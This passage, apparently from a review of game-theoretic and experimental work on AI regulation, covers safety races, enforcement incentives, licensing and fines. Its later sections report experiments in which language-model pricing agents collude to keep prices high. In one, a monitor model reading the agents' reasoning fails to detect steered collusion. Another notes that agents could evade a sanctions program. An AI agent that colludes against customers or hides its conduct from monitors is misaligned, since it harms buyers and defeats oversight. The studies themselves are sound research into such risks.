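Safety work by one firm in the supply chain helps the other, but among rivals it can put the firm doing it at a disadvantage. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which developers need a number of rounds to reach a breakthrough. In each round, a developer either follows safety procedures or skips them. Skipping them saves the developer money and speeds it up, but risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback rises with the share of rounds in which the developer skipped the procedures.

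In the main example, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and an unsafe one is 1.5 times as fast. The winner gets a prize of 10,000, which developers split if they finish together. Each round also brings revenue of 4, and safety costs 1 per round, but both amounts are small enough to ignore here. Two safe developers earn 5,000 each over 100 rounds, or 50 per round. Two unsafe ones finish in about 67 rounds, so each earns 75 per round if there is no setback. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and the safe one gets nothing. The table multiplies the unsafe developer's earnings by its chance of avoiding a setback.

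| Chance of a setback | Both safe, each earns | Both unsafe, each earns | Unsafe against a safe rival | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 | Unsafe |
| 75% | 50 | 19 | 38 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 50 | 8 | 15 | Safe |

An unsafe developer moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, and two thresholds for the chance of a setback separate three zones. Developers as a group do better when everyone is safe if the chance exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% here, but safe behaviour spreads only if the chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, because unsafe behaviour takes over even though everyone would earn more by being safe. In the compliance zone, above 78%, developers are safe without being forced. In the innovation zone, below 33%, unsafe development spreads and earns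 more.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulation improves welfare only in the dilemma zone, has no effect in the compliance zone and reduces welfare in the innovation zone. At a 20% chance of a setback, for example, forcing both developers to be safe would cut their earnings from 60 to 50 per round. They therefore warn against imposing rules without knowing how risky and how fast the race is.

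The warning about over-regulation depends on measuring welfare as the average benefit to the developers. Sharing the damage from a setback among the competitors did not change the zones. But a serious AI accident could also hurt people outside the race. In the example, each developer gains 10 per round from unsafe development. If each developer's unsafe work does more than 10 of harm to outsiders per round, forcing both to be safe is better for society, even in the innovation zone.

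### Imitation instead of calculation

The row for a 75% chance of a setback shows how this kind of model differs from the earlier ones. If its rival is safe, a developer earns 50 by being safe and 38 by being unsafe. If its rival is unsafe, it earns nothing by being safe and 19 by being unsafe. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one with both developers safe and one with both unsafe, and a developer can't work out by calculation alone which to expect.

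Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory. They simulate 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing better, rather than calculate a best response, and that occasionally make mistakes or experiment. If half the developers are safe and opponents meet at random, safe developers earn 25 on average and unsafe ones earn about 28. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads, even though developers would earn more if all were safe, and none would then gain by switching alone.

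Imitation is a reasonable assumption for habits that spread across an industry, such as how much testing firms consider normal. It fits a contest between a handful of frontier developers less well, because they have few competitors to copy, a race that ends in a breakthrough may happen only once, and they can think ahead. In the 75% case, two developers that trusted each other could both stay safe, and a regulator might help just by letting each see what the other is doing.

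### Fines in a short race and a long one

Han and colleagues include a simple form of regulation, in which a developer that acts unsafely has some chance of being caught each round and losing that round's earnings. This makes almost no difference in a short race. Neither threshold depends on the chance of detection, because a developer that is caught loses at most 4 in revenue for the round, while the prize is worth 100 per round.

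An expected fine that grew with the prize could change the outcome. At a 60% chance of a setback, a developer gains 10 per round by being unsafe if its rival is safe, and 30 if its rival is unsafe, so the expected fine must exceed 10 in the first case and 30 in the second. An expected fine between these values can keep a safe industry safe, but gives developers in an unsafe one no reason to change. If developers imitate each other, starting with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones, safe behaviour spreads once the expected fine exceeds 20. The basic condition from the two-player game leaves out this dependence on what other developers do. Because of it, a regulator can succeed with a smaller fine if it acts before corner-cutting becomes normal.

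Losing a round's revenue has more effect in a long race. If the breakthrough takes a million rounds, the prize of 10,000 is worth only 0.01 per round. Unsafe behaviour then becomes rare when either the chance of detection or the chance of a setback is high enough. Some developers play tit for tat, beginning with a safe round. In a long race, this strategy withstands unsafe rivals better than unconditional safety when detection is rare, but worse when detection is frequent. In a short race it hardly helps, because a single safe round is enough to put a developer behind a faster rival.

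### Regulators that gain nothing from enforcing

The inspection game assumed that the regulator wanted to avert harm. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, noting that governments may delegate enforcement to private audit firms with their own profits to consider. Its model has three populations: users who adopt an AI system or don't, developers who comply with the rules or don't, and regulators who enforce them or don't.

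In their main example, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its product. Complying costs the developer 0.5, and a regulator that enforces the rules imposes a penalty of 1.5 on a developer that does not comply. The regulator receives 4 in funding whenever a user adopts. Enforcement costs the regulator 0.5, and punishing a developer costs it another 0.5.

The regulator gets the same funding whether it enforces or not, so it always does better by not enforcing. Developers then have no reason to comply, however large the nominal penalty. Users adopt only if an unsafe product is still better for them than no product. This result is more pessimistic than Tsebelis's, in which the police still patrol some of the time.

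Alalawi and colleagues first try rewarding regulators for each violator they catch. Suppose the reward exceeds the cost of punishing by 1.5, and all users adopt. Enforcement then pays only if

1.5 × share of developers that defect > 0.5,

that is, if more than a third of developers defect. Compliance pays only if more than a third of regulators enforce. When many developers defect, regulators start to enforce, and developers respond by complying. Regulators then find too few violators to cover their costs and stop, so defection returns. In some of the simulations, this cycle continues indefinitely. Raising the net reward from 1.5 to 5 would lower the point at which enforcement pays from a third to a tenth, but a regulator that earns its living from violations always needs some.

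Rewards work even less well when an unsafe product does users more harm than good. Users then avoid it, and because the penalty and the reward both depend on someone using the product, regulators have no violators to catch and developers have no reason to become safe.

The second remedy relies on users who know each regulator's reputation and adopt a product only if its regulator enforces the rules. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding of 4 to save the 0.5 that enforcement costs. It therefore enforces even when every developer complies, which removes the cause of the cycle. The penalty still has to exceed the 0.5 that a developer saves by defecting, but as long as enforcement is cheap, regulators no longer need a large reward for catching violators. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding it brings in, regulators stop enforcing again. Users who insist on enforcement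 then miss out on products that would have benefited them despite some risk.

This second cost is likely to be high for frontier AI. Alalawi and colleagues point out that evaluating such systems takes expensive computing hardware and staff whom developers also want to hire. They recommend that governments build their own ability to assess large models and subsidise organisations that make regulation more effective.

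These simulations also use imitation, and the rule they follow is quite noisy. If switching from strategy *A* to strategy *B* would raise a player's payoff by *d*, the player switches with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*βd*)),

where *β* measures how strongly payoffs influence choices. (It is unrelated to the safety levels in the supply-chain model.) At the value of 0.1 in their example, a player copies a strategy that earns 3.5 more only about 59% of the time. The results are therefore shares of time that a population spends in each state, and they shouldn't be read as predictions of what one regulator will do.

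### Users who trust or check

The remedy that relies on users assumes that they know how good each regulator is and lose nothing by finding out. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), checking the developer lowers the user's payoff. The model has a fixed penalty for unsafe products instead of a regulator as a player. The user and developer interact for ten rounds, and trusting the developer means checking it less often.

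Some users always adopt without checking, and some never adopt. Others check every round and stop adopting when they find that the product is unsafe. A fourth group checks every round until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then keep adopting but check only a quarter of the time. A fifth group checks every round until they have seen three unsafe rounds in a row, then stay away from the product while checking only a quarter of the time.

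In one simulation, a developer earns 4 from each sale, spends 0.5 if it makes the product safe, and pays a penalty of only 0.1 if it doesn't. If its users never check, it earns 3.9 per round by being unsafe and 3.5 by being safe. If its users check, an unsafe developer sells to them only in the first round and averages 0.39 per round. When everyone is willing to try the product, the developer therefore earns more by being safe if at least about 11% of users check, so a minority of careful users can protect the rest even when the penalty is far below the cost of safety.

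Checking helps keep developers safe, but it lowers the payoff of the users who do it. If every developer is safe, a user who checks learns nothing, so users copy those who have stopped checking. When this loss is small, enough users keep checking to keep developers safe. At a loss of 0.5 per check, compared with a benefit of 4 from a safe product, safety rises and falls in cycles. At a loss of 1, developers take advantage of trusting users, who then abandon the product, and the developers remain unsafe.

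Bashir and colleagues show that when the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, the state in which all users adopt and all developers are safe is stable without checking. But if unsafe products harm users, the state in which no users adopt and all developers are unsafe is also stable, however large the penalty. A developer without customers gains nothing by paying for safety and has no sales on which to be fined. A regulator that raises fines after the public has lost confidence may therefore see no improvement for a long time.

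In this model, a check always reveals whether the product is safe. That may be roughly true when a user can verify an answer against a reliable source, but an ordinary user can't test whether a model would help someone make a weapon. For such dangers, users could at most check the auditors, which again raises the problem of how to tell a good regulator from a bad one.

### Competing private regulators

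Under a proposal known as regulatory markets, private regulators would compete to supervise AI companies and would have to meet goals set by legislatures. Competition might lead the regulators to find better and cheaper ways of measuring risk, but it might also lead them to attract companies by being lenient. In the example from Alalawi and colleagues, a developer earns 3.5 by complying under an enforcing regulator and 4 by defecting under a lax one. If developers choose their regulators and users can't tell which regulators are lax, developers will all choose lax ones.

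*Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, a proposal from 2026, addresses this race to the bottom. It would base enforcement on the outcomes people experience, changing licences as evidence accumulates. It aims for a separating equilibrium, in which models that serve public welfare are treated differently from those that harm it. The proposal uses a statistical method called testing by betting. Singh and colleagues used the same idea for licences whose value grew with each correct test answer.

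Such a licence could separate careful private regulators from lax ones, though this may take years. Suppose that harmful incidents occur in 2% of months under a careful regulator and in 10% under a lax one. The licensing authority gives each regulator a starting score of 1, then multiplies it by 1.089 after each month without an incident and by 0.2 after each month with one. A score of 20 earns a permanent licence. For a lax regulator, the average multiplier is 1, so it can't expect its score to grow, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever earning the licence. A careful regulator typically needs about 58 months to earn it.

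If both incident rates were ten times lower, reaching the same certainty would take about 50 years. Licences tied to outcomes therefore suit frequent, visible harms such as wrongful refusals of credit. For rare disasters, the authority would have to count near misses or failed tests instead, and a private regulator could then improve its score by not looking for them. The regulator could also blame incidents on its clients, or attract safer clients without regulating any of them well.

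Users can judge private regulators only if they know which regulator examined which model and how. Alalawi and colleagues therefore propose a public register of models. They also suggest that regulators publish their planned tests in advance and later explain how they dealt with unexpected findings. If someone reads these reports, a lax regulator would find it harder to pass off a superficial check as thorough.

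### Why the models disagree

Viscusi and Zeckhauser advised a regulator with limited fines to relax its standard because they worried that firms would break a strict one. Laufer and colleagues, who assumed that every firm would comply, found that weak standards can do harm. Both problems appear at once in the extended supply-chain model. An expected fine below 0.037 can't enforce a standard of 1 for the specialist, but lowering the standard to 0.45 may leave the product less safe than it would be with no rule. A regulator in that position would do better to put a modest standard on the general developer, which raises final safety to 0.75 in the example if the general developer complies. Because the general developer gains 0.0625 by ignoring the rule, the regulator would have to concentrate its limited enforcement on that firm.

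The models also give different results when regulators are paid for the violators they catch. Rewards help in the model of Alalawi and colleagues, where regulators only react to what they see, but they increase violations in Andreozzi's, where the inspector moves first. Funding regulators for enforcing the rules, whether or not anyone breaks them, avoids this conflict because regulators then gain nothing from violations.

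In nearly every model that allows developers to defect, deterring them requires an expected loss greater than what they gain by defecting. In Bashir and colleagues' model, when users don't check, the penalty must exceed the cost of safety. In Alalawi and colleagues' model, the penalty matters only to the extent that regulators enforce it. In a race, developers who skip tests also gain a better chance at the prize, so a fine based on the cost of those tests would be far too small.

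Another result is that good behaviour weakens the checking that produced it. This holds whether players calculate their best strategy or imitate others, which makes it more credible than most results. Police relax in Tsebelis's game, regulators stop enforcing when they find few violators, and users stop checking developers that have been safe. The remedies differ, but each gives the checker a reason to keep checking that doesn't depend on finding violations. A public regulator could have a legal duty to inspect, and a private one could lose income as soon as it stops.

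The advice on whom to regulate is much less robust, because it changes with the size of the fine, how firms share revenue and whether customers pay for safety. The zones in the race model are no more robust, since they depend on the chance of a setback and the time a developer gains by skipping safety work. Nobody has measured either for frontier AI, and developers that want lighter rules have a reason to report a low chance of a setback and a large gain in time.

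## Experiments with people, firms and language models

Researchers have tested several of the simpler predictions by changing a fine or an inspection rate and observing how people or firms respond. Laboratory games come closest to the theory because the experimenter sets every payoff. Field experiments study real parents, factories and workplaces, but with less control. The newest studies use language models as the players; they cost little to run, but their results are hard to interpret.

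### Raising the penalty in an inspection game

In Tsebelis's model, a higher penalty reduces inspections and leaves violations unchanged. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this with 196 subjects. Half could steal from each other, and the other half could pay to inspect them. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, give a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, run at the University of Leipzig.

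The subjects earned money in a quiz and then played 30 rounds, with new partners each time. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to check one person and received 10 if that person had stolen. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. One group started with the low penalty and the other with the high one, so the order of the penalties couldn't explain the result.

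The table compares the equilibrium predictions for these payoffs with the middle half of the rates observed across rounds.

| | Theft, low penalty | Theft, high penalty | Inspection, low penalty | Inspection, high penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equilibrium prediction** | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| **Group with low penalty first** | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| **Group with high penalty first** | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

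Going by the midpoints of these ranges, the higher penalty cut theft by about 20 percentage points in both groups, although the theory predicts no change. Inspections fell by about 16 points in one group and 10 in the other, compared with the 63 points the theory predicts.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters only because people are imperfect strategists. They simulated players who learn from experience but whose decisions are partly random. The simulated players matched the equilibrium on average when there was no randomness, and matched the human subjects when about half of each decision was left to chance. But that much randomness pulls every rate towards 50%, and the observed rates were already not far from 50%, so the fit isn't strong evidence for their explanation.

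A simpler account is that the inspectors adjusted too little and the potential thieves responded sensibly to the inspection rate they faced. In the group that started with the low penalty, the inspection rate was about 52% before the penalty rose, so a theft earned 5 − 0.52 × 6, or about 1.9 points on average. After the penalty rose, the inspection rate fell only to about 36% and a theft lost about 3.9 points on average, so stealing less was the right response. This is Becker's calculation, and it works here because the inspection rate fell too little to offset the higher penalty. A public regulator with an annual budget and a fixed staff is also slow to change its inspection rate, so a higher fine could reduce violations for some time. Rauhut found that subjects learned slowly, and 15 rounds at each penalty may be too few to show whether violations would eventually have risen again.

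*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman, Sefton and van der Veen, 2014) compares fines with bonuses in a game where the inspector collects the fines and pays the bonuses. In theory, fines should then reduce violations, as they did in the running example when the regulator kept the money. Bonuses for compliance should increase violations, because the inspector has to pay whenever it finds someone compliant and so inspects less often. If the regulator in the running example paid 20 to every developer it found compliant, the equilibrium defection rate would rise from 10% to about 36%.

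In the experiment, fines deterred violations, but bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted. Small rewards for passing an inspection may therefore be less dangerous than the equilibrium implies, at least when the people involved don't calculate each other's incentives closely.

### Certainty against severity

Under the basic condition, a higher detection probability and a larger fine are interchangeable. Lana Friesen's *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012) reports a laboratory experiment on compliance with regulations. She raised either the probability of punishment or its size, increasing the expected fine by the same amount in both cases. Raising the size improved compliance more than raising the probability.

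This supports Becker's case for high fines and rare detection more strongly than he needed, since his argument requires only that fines and detection have equal effects. It also conflicts with the studies of felonies that Becker cited, in which the probability of conviction usually mattered more. One possible reason is that laboratory subjects know the probability, while a burglar has to guess it and may not think about the sentence at all. A large AI company is probably more like the laboratory subjects in that respect, but it may not share their aversion to risk, because a fine that would alarm a person can be a minor expense for a company. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a regulator could cut inspections and more than make up for it with larger fines.

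### Inspections that depend on past conduct

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator* (2004), Clark, Friesen and Muller tested whether a regulator needs fewer inspections if it treats past violators more strictly. Their subjects faced Harrington's scheme, Friesen's variant, which has no inspections in the lenient group, or random audits with the same odds for everyone.

Random auditing produced the highest compliance, Friesen's scheme needed the fewest inspections, and Harrington's came between them on both measures. The result agrees with the theory, in which leverage saves inspections by tolerating violations. It also strengthens the case against using leverage for duties where even one violation is unacceptable, because the subjects didn't make up for the lighter inspection by being more honest than the model predicts.

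Cason and Gangadharan tested Harrington's scheme on its own, varying the cost of compliance and the chance of moving between groups. As Harrington's model predicts, violations increased when compliance became more expensive and when subjects became less likely to change groups. But subjects changed their behaviour gradually, whereas the model predicts sudden jumps at a threshold. Cason and Gangadharan explained this with a model in which people make mistakes, and make them more often when a mistake costs little.

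Gradual responses matter for a regulator that plans to inspect just often enough. Suppose that in the running example the chance of compliance is

1 / (1 + e^(−0.05 × (expected fine − 100))),

where 0.05 is an illustrative value for how sharply developers respond. At an inspection rate of 25%, the expected fine equals the cost of compliance and only half of developers comply. Getting 90% of them to comply takes an inspection rate of about 36%. There is also some consolation for a regulator that falls short of the threshold, because at 20% about 27% of developers still comply, where the exact model predicts none.

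### The day-care fine

A fine can increase violations, which none of these laboratory results explains. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports such a case from a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. At first, parents who collected their children late kept a teacher waiting but paid nothing. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than three US dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late, while the other four served as a control group. Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled, and they stayed at that level after the centres dropped the fine in week 17.

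The basic condition can explain why the fine failed to deter parents, but not why late pickups increased. The fine was under 1% of the monthly fee and less than an hour's pay for a babysitter. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for the increase. Parents may have treated the fine as the price of a service, and so stopped feeling guilty about imposing on a teacher. Or they may have feared something worse until they learned from the fine how little the centre was prepared to do.

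In both explanations, the fine weakened a second deterrent. Suppose compliance costs a developer 100, and conscience and fear of public criticism are together equivalent to a loss of 110. The developer complies without any fine. If the regulator introduces an expected fine of 20 and the other pressures fall by half, to 55, the total is 75 and the developer stops complying. An expected fine of 45 would raise the total to 100, equal to the cost of compliance, and one above 100 would deter the developer even if the other pressures vanished.

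The result is therefore a warning about token fines, and doesn't show that large corporate fines backfire. The day-care fine also differed from a regulatory fine in that it carried no finding of wrongdoing, whereas a public decision against a company can damage its reputation as well as cost it money. The warning seems most relevant to small, fixed penalties for late reports or missing documents, which a company might budget for as a fee. Abolishing the day-care fine didn't bring the old behaviour back, which is a further reason not to start with a trivial amount.

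Kube and Traxler (2010) found that legal sanctions partly displaced subjects' own enforcement of social norms in a laboratory game about contributions to a common good. Compliance still rose, and enforcement cost less. Fines can therefore weaken informal pressure and still do more good than harm.

### Random inspections of real workplaces and factories

A Californian programme chose workplaces in hazardous industries at random for safety inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspections had no detectable effect on employment, sales or the firms' survival.

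This experiment measures the effect of a visit, while the inspection game is mainly about the threat of one, which was the same for both groups beforehand. In the basic condition, a past visit should change a firm's behaviour only if it changes what the firm expects to happen next. Inspected firms may have revised their estimate of the detection probability, or inspectors may have pointed out hazards that managers had missed. The second possibility would be good news for AI regulation, because the effect wouldn't depend on the fine.

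Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) reported a less encouraging result in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They worked with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, on an experiment with 960 industrial plants. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance at these plants rose only slightly.

The extra visits found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's usual visits, which it targeted using what it knew about each plant. Duflo and colleagues estimated that under this targeting, half of the plants would get less than one visit a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. They modeled the targeting and used the experiment to estimate the model's parameters. By their estimate, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number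 assigned at random.

An example shows why random inspections can prevent much less harm than targeted ones. Suppose that, without inspections, 10 of 100 developers would each cause 500 units of harm and the other 90 would each cause 10. The regulator can inspect 20 developers, and each inspection prevents that developer's harm. If it chooses at random, it inspects on average 2 of the dangerous developers and 18 of the others, preventing 1,180 units of harm. If tip-offs and past results help it choose 20 developers that include 8 of the dangerous ones, it prevents 4,120. This advantage comes entirely from the information used to choose whom to inspect.

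The regulator in Gujarat also reserved its costly penalties for extreme violations. Doubling inspections therefore didn't double the detection probability, which here means the probability that a violation is sanctioned. Under the basic condition, extra inspections that seldom lead to sanctions should have little effect.

Neither experiment settles how to choose which AI developers to inspect. The Gujarat regulator had years of experience with its plants, and pollution leaves physical evidence. A new AI regulator may know much less, so targeting would help it less at first. Developers that know the regulator considers them safe also have little to fear from purely targeted inspections. As a compromise, the regulator could pick developers at random but give riskier ones higher odds of selection. Every developer would then have some chance of being inspected, and the random selection would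 let the regulator estimate how common violations are among developers it doesn't suspect.

### Language models as users, developers and regulators

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the game of Alalawi and colleagues. The same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played the user, the developer and the regulator. Each agent saw the payoffs in its prompt and couldn't communicate with the others. The penalty stayed at 1.5, so the experiment can't show the effect of larger or smaller fines. The researchers varied the regulator's reward for catching violators, the cost of enforcement, the harm from unsafe products, and whether users took account of the regulator's reputation.

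The table gives the main tendencies when the agents played once.

| Players | Users ignore reputation | Users rely on reputation |
|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary theory** | Users adopt, developers defect, regulators don't enforce | Adoption and compliance if enforcement is cheap, neither if it is expensive |
| **GPT-4o** | Users mostly refuse, developers vary, regulators often enforce | Users mostly adopt, developers comply, regulators enforce |
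| **Mistral Large** | Similar to GPT-4o if enforcement is cheap; if it is expensive, adoption, compliance and enforcement | Users refuse, developers defect, regulators don't enforce |

The remedy that worked in theory, having users insist on a reputable regulator, worked with GPT-4o but failed with Mistral Large, even when enforcement was cheap. When the game was repeated over ten rounds, GPT-4o developers and regulators began by cooperating but did so less and less, while cooperation among the Mistral agents dipped and then recovered. When the researchers gave one agent at a time a personality, such as a cautious user or a lenient regulator, distrust and defection became the main outcome with both models.

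A higher reward tended to make GPT-4o regulators enforce more often, which agrees with the theory. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices depend on both the payoffs and attitudes learned from training data, such as public distrust of AI companies. If they are right, the choices partly reflect existing opinions about regulation that the experiment was supposed to test.

### A model that fines other models

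*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports an experiment in which one language model fined others for keeping prices high. Two or three agents, each running a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. The price would be about $1.47 under full competition and about $1.93 if the firms acted as one monopoly. Another copy of the model, called the warden, could fine each firm.

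The table shows how far profits rose above the competitive level, averaged over 20 runs. On this scale, 0% is the profit under full competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly.

| Instruction to the pricing agents | Number of agents | Without fines | With fines | Share of profit taken in fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 2 | 44% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Maximise profit | 3 | 15% | 31% | 2.8% |
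| Hint that cooperation pays | 2 | 32% | 47% | 4.8% |
| Hint that cooperation pays | 3 | 42% | 28% | 5.4% |
| Collude | 2 | 61% | 56% | 4.1% |
| Collude | 3 | 64% | 75% | 2.8% |

The fines had no consistent effect on collusion. It fell in three of the six comparisons and rose in the other three, and the margins of error overlap in all six.

That is roughly what the basic condition predicts, because the fines were too small. Two agents told to maximise profit earned about 27.4 each per round without fines, compared with 22.3 under competition, so colluding gained each of them about 5. The warden's fines took away a little over 1. Its prompt asked it to keep prices low but also to fine the firms as little as possible, with minimal effect on their profits. Because the experiment tested a lenient regulator, it isn't evidence that fines don't work on AI agents.

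The wording of the pricing agents' own prompts had clearer effects, which depended on the model. Telling the small DeepSeek agents to avoid collusion lowered their profits but raised the average price from $1.67 to $1.90, so both firms and customers lost. Adding a warning that penalties could be catastrophic for the business didn't help. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the instruction to avoid collusion alone lowered prices from about $1.55 to the competitive level, so there was no room for the warning to improve the result. The researchers didn't test actual fines on GPT-5.4.

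They also found that the agents' written reasoning was poor evidence of collusion. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they could move its pricing from almost fully competitive to 78% of the way to monopoly profits. Another model that read the reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout that range. A regulator that relied on such records to prove violations would have a low probability of detecting them, however many records it collected.

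Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested escalating sanctions in *Institutional AI*. Pairs of agents decided how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by each taking over the market for one good. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with some pairs using the same model and others using different ones. One condition had no rules, another added a written ban on collusion to the agents' prompts, and in the third a program monitored the market and moved offenders from a warning to a fine and then to suspension. Agents could earn back good standing, much as in Harrington's scheme, and received a notice of their status every round.

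| Condition | Severe collusion, share of 90 runs |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50% |
| Automatic sanctions | 5.6% |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. The average score fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8 with sanctions, on a scale from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), so milder forms remained common.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed the sanctions around a version of the basic condition in which the expected loss includes suspension, which a small fine can't match. This probably explains some of the contrast with the warden, but the two experiments also used different models and markets. Because fines, suspension, rewards and notices were applied together, the result can't show how much the fines contributed. The test is also somewhat circular, because the program penalised agents for dividing the market and the researchers measured collusion by how far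 the agents divided it. Agents that found another way to keep prices high would have appeared to stop colluding.

### Why simulated companies are poor stand-ins

A language model whose prompt includes "fine: 1.5" loses nothing by paying it, and has no shareholders, legal department or rivals hiring away its staff. A company's decision to skip a safety test passes through several people with different interests, but these experiments reduce it to one answer to one prompt. Changing the model or a sentence of the prompt can reverse the result, and nobody knows which combination of model and prompt most resembles a real developer.

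Running the simulation more often doesn't solve this. Ninety runs with three models give a precise estimate of how those models behave under that prompt, but they aren't equivalent to observing ninety independent companies. The models also change quickly. GPT-4o was already old by 2026, and the difference between the small DeepSeek model and GPT-5.4 shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of model.

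The simulations are better evidence about AI agents that companies put in charge of prices, purchases or compliance, such as the purchasing agents studied by Okamoto and colleagues. For such agents, the sensitivity to models and prompts is itself a finding, because it means a regulator would have to test the actual system a company uses. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* similarly proposes that agents pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions.

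### Where the experiments agree with the models

Experiments with people support the direction of most predictions about a single developer. Violations increase with the cost of compliance and decrease with the fine, and schemes that depend on past conduct lead to less compliance but need fewer inspections. The pricing agents' behavior also fits the predictions, since fines worth a fraction of the gain didn't stop them.

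The main disagreement is over how closely each side responds to the other. In equilibrium, inspectors respond to a higher penalty by inspecting less, so violations don't fall, and a bonus for compliance increases them. Experimental subjects paid more attention to their own payoffs than to their opponent's, and both effects were weaker than predicted or absent. This favours Becker's simpler account over Tsebelis's as long as inspection rates adjust slowly, but it doesn't help a regulator whose funding falls whenever violations become rare.

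The sharp thresholds also disappeared. A regulator that sets the detection probability exactly where a calculating developer would switch to complying should therefore expect considerable defection. It needs to set the probability higher, by a margin beyond the one that covers errors in estimating costs. The day-care study contradicts the basic condition more directly, because the fine there made behaviour worse. This conflict arises only when a fine is too small to make up for the pressure it displaces, which is a reason to set a minimum fine as well as a cap.

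## Studies of fined industries

American regulators have fined factories for decades over pollution, hazardous waste and unsafe workplaces. Economists can use the regulators' records to check whether companies with real money at stake respond to fines as the experimental subjects did.

These records are hard to interpret because they usually include a violation only if an inspector found it. Suppose that 20 of 100 plants are in violation and the regulator inspects a fifth of the plants at random, so it records 4 violations on average. If it starts inspecting two-fifths and the number of violators falls to 15, it records an average of 6. Recorded violations rise by half even though actual violations fall by a quarter. Regulators also target suspected violators, so the most heavily inspected plants may have the worst records.

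Researchers can try to model detection separately. Stafford (2003) had hazardous waste compliance data only for inspected facilities, so she used a censored bivariate probit, which jointly estimates the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation. Others correct for the regulator's choice of targets. *When and Why Do Plants Comply* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005), a study of air pollution at American paper mills in the 1980s, found after such a correction that more enforcement went with better compliance.

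### One mill's fine and its neighbours

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills in 23 jurisdictions from 1988 to 1996. Such mills must report each month how much organic waste and suspended matter they discharge, whether or not an inspector visits, so they report their own violations. The mills committed 423 violations during the study period. Regulators made 2,132 inspections, took 44 formal non-monetary actions, such as orders and notices, and imposed 24 fines.

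Self-reports are useful only if they are honest. If mills normally under-reported, they would probably tell the truth with an inspector present, so reported violations would rise during inspections. Shimshack and Ward found no significant rise. Their test would miss an under-reporting mill that cut its pollution for the visit, and mills had some warning because inspectors had to discuss their plans with managers first. Shimshack and Ward also point out that employees who falsify a report risk prison, whereas an ordinary pollution fine falls on the company. Self-reports were less reliable in Montevideo, where *Effectiveness of the Enforcement of Industrial Emission Standards* found that more than a third of industrial plants under-reported on average and that enforcement had no significant effect on the organic pollution they reported.

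In a simple analysis, the American mills that had received a formal order or notice were more likely to violate in the following year. Shimshack and Ward attribute such patterns to regulators targeting mills that are likely to violate. They adjusted for each mill's average record over the whole period and predicted its inspections from the inspection rate at other mills in the same jurisdiction that month. After these corrections, orders and notices had no detectable effect on violations.

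One additional fine reduced the violation rate across the jurisdiction by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this was general deterrence, the effect of punishing one company on the behaviour of others. Specific deterrence, the extra effect on the fined mill itself, was small and not statistically significant. An additional inspection also reduced violations, but by much less.

The average fine was only $48,000, so the money alone can't explain other mills' strong reaction. Shimshack and Ward suggest that mills don't know the detection probability and learn about it from what happens to their neighbours. Suppose a developer that saves 100 by defecting thinks the regulator is equally likely to be strict, sanctioning 40% of violations, or lax, sanctioning 5%. It puts the detection probability at 22.5%, so a fine of 400 gives an expected fine of 90, and it defects. If the regulator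 then fines a rival for a violation, the developer should raise its estimate of the chance that the regulator is strict from 50% to 89%. The expected fine rises to 144 and the developer complies, although nobody has inspected it. If it then sees the regulator ignore four violations, the expected fine drops to about 98 and it defects again. The estimated effect on neighbouring mills also faded, from 64% in the first year to about 27% in the second.

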